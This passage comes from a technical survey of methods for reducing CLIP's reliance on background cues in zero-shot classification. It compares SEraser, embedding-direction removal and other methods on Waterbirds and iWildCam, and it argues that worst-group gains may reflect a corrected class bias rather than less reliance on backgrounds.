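With ViT-B/32, SEraser raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 40.0 to 65.3 percent, while masking the background raised it only to 51.5 percent. SEraser adjusts the prompt and leaves the image whole, which may avoid some of the problems CLIP has with masked images. With BLIP-2, another vision-language model, SEraser raised worst-group accuracy only from 28.2 to 34.7 percent, no better than masking.

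SEraser needs no group labels, but in this form someone must know that the background is the problem. Ma and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need this knowledge and uses the four corner patches of each picture instead of the background. It assumes only that a model should not classify a picture from a small piece of it. On selected difficult bird species, it raised accuracy from 12.1 to 26.2 percent. All versions require extra optimisation for every test picture, and they can remove useful evidence, such as the snow around the skier knee-deep in powder, which is most of what identifies the skis.

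*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, which rebuilds image embeddings without their background parts, leaves the prompts alone. It rotates the 50 directions that describe the pictures so that each picture depends strongly on only a few of them, which tends to give each direction a recognisable meaning. If $z_j$ is the strength of direction $v_j$ in a picture, and $S$ is the set of directions that represent backgrounds, the edited embedding is

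$$\tilde f(x)=\sum_{j\notin S} z_j\,v_j .$$

Texts about birds and backgrounds determine which directions belong to $S$, so the method needs advance knowledge of the cue, though no group labels.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32 rose from 38.1 to 60.7 percent. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave only 39.0 percent, so the gain comes from removing the background directions rather than from the compression.

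With the same edit, zero-shot accuracy on iWildCam rose from 6.2 to 18.8 percent, but perhaps only because the model chose a common class such as *empty* more often. Recall, averaged over species, rose only from 0.002 to 0.006. With 182 classes, a model that gave the same answer to every picture would reach about 0.005.

### What the Waterbirds scores can show

The table collects the main worst-group results. "Before" means zero-shot CLIP with the same model in the same paper.

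| Method | Model | Before | After | Group labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarFT | ViT-B/16 | 25.9 | 40.2 | No | A general list of backgrounds |
| Yang and colleagues, cue term on images | ViT-L/14@336 | 34.0 | 90.5 | Yes | Training on Waterbirds |
| PerceptionCLIP, longer list | ViT-L/14 | 44.6 | 61.1 | No | The kind of context |
| BEE prompts | ViT-L/14 | 35.2 | 50.3 | No | Labelled training pictures |
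| SEraser | ViT-L/14 | 32.9 | 58.9 | No | Knowing that the cue is the background |
| Removing background directions | ViT-B/32 | 38.1 | 60.7 | No | Texts about birds and backgrounds |

The starting scores for ViT-L/14 range from 32.9 to 44.6 percent, probably because the papers use different prompts, so the final scores cannot be used to rank the methods. Even the gain within a row is ambiguous, because CLIP favours one of the two class names regardless of background. In the results of Yang and colleagues, the original ViT-L/14@336 model answered *landbird* too often on both backgrounds, recognising 99.3 percent of landbirds on land and 90.2 percent on water, but only 55.6 percent of waterbirds on water and 34.0 percent on land.

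A method could improve the worst group by correcting this preference, without making the model less dependent on backgrounds. Suppose the difference between the two class scores is normally distributed in each group, with the same spread. Adding a constant in favour of *waterbird* could then raise worst-group accuracy from 34 to about 67 percent, more than half the way to the best result in the table. Average accuracy, weighted by the sizes of the training groups, would also rise, from 88.5 to about 91 percent. SEraser makes such a correction almost by design, since a uniform prediction on the background also rules out a general preference for one class.

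Accuracy on all four groups would help show whether a method relies less on the background or just favours the label *waterbird*. Favouring *waterbird* raises accuracy for waterbirds on land but lowers it for landbirds on water, while relying less on the background should raise both. FLYP lowered accuracy for both of these minority groups on Waterbirds, which suggests that it increased reliance on the background. For methods with only worst-group and average accuracy reported, it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from relying less on the background.
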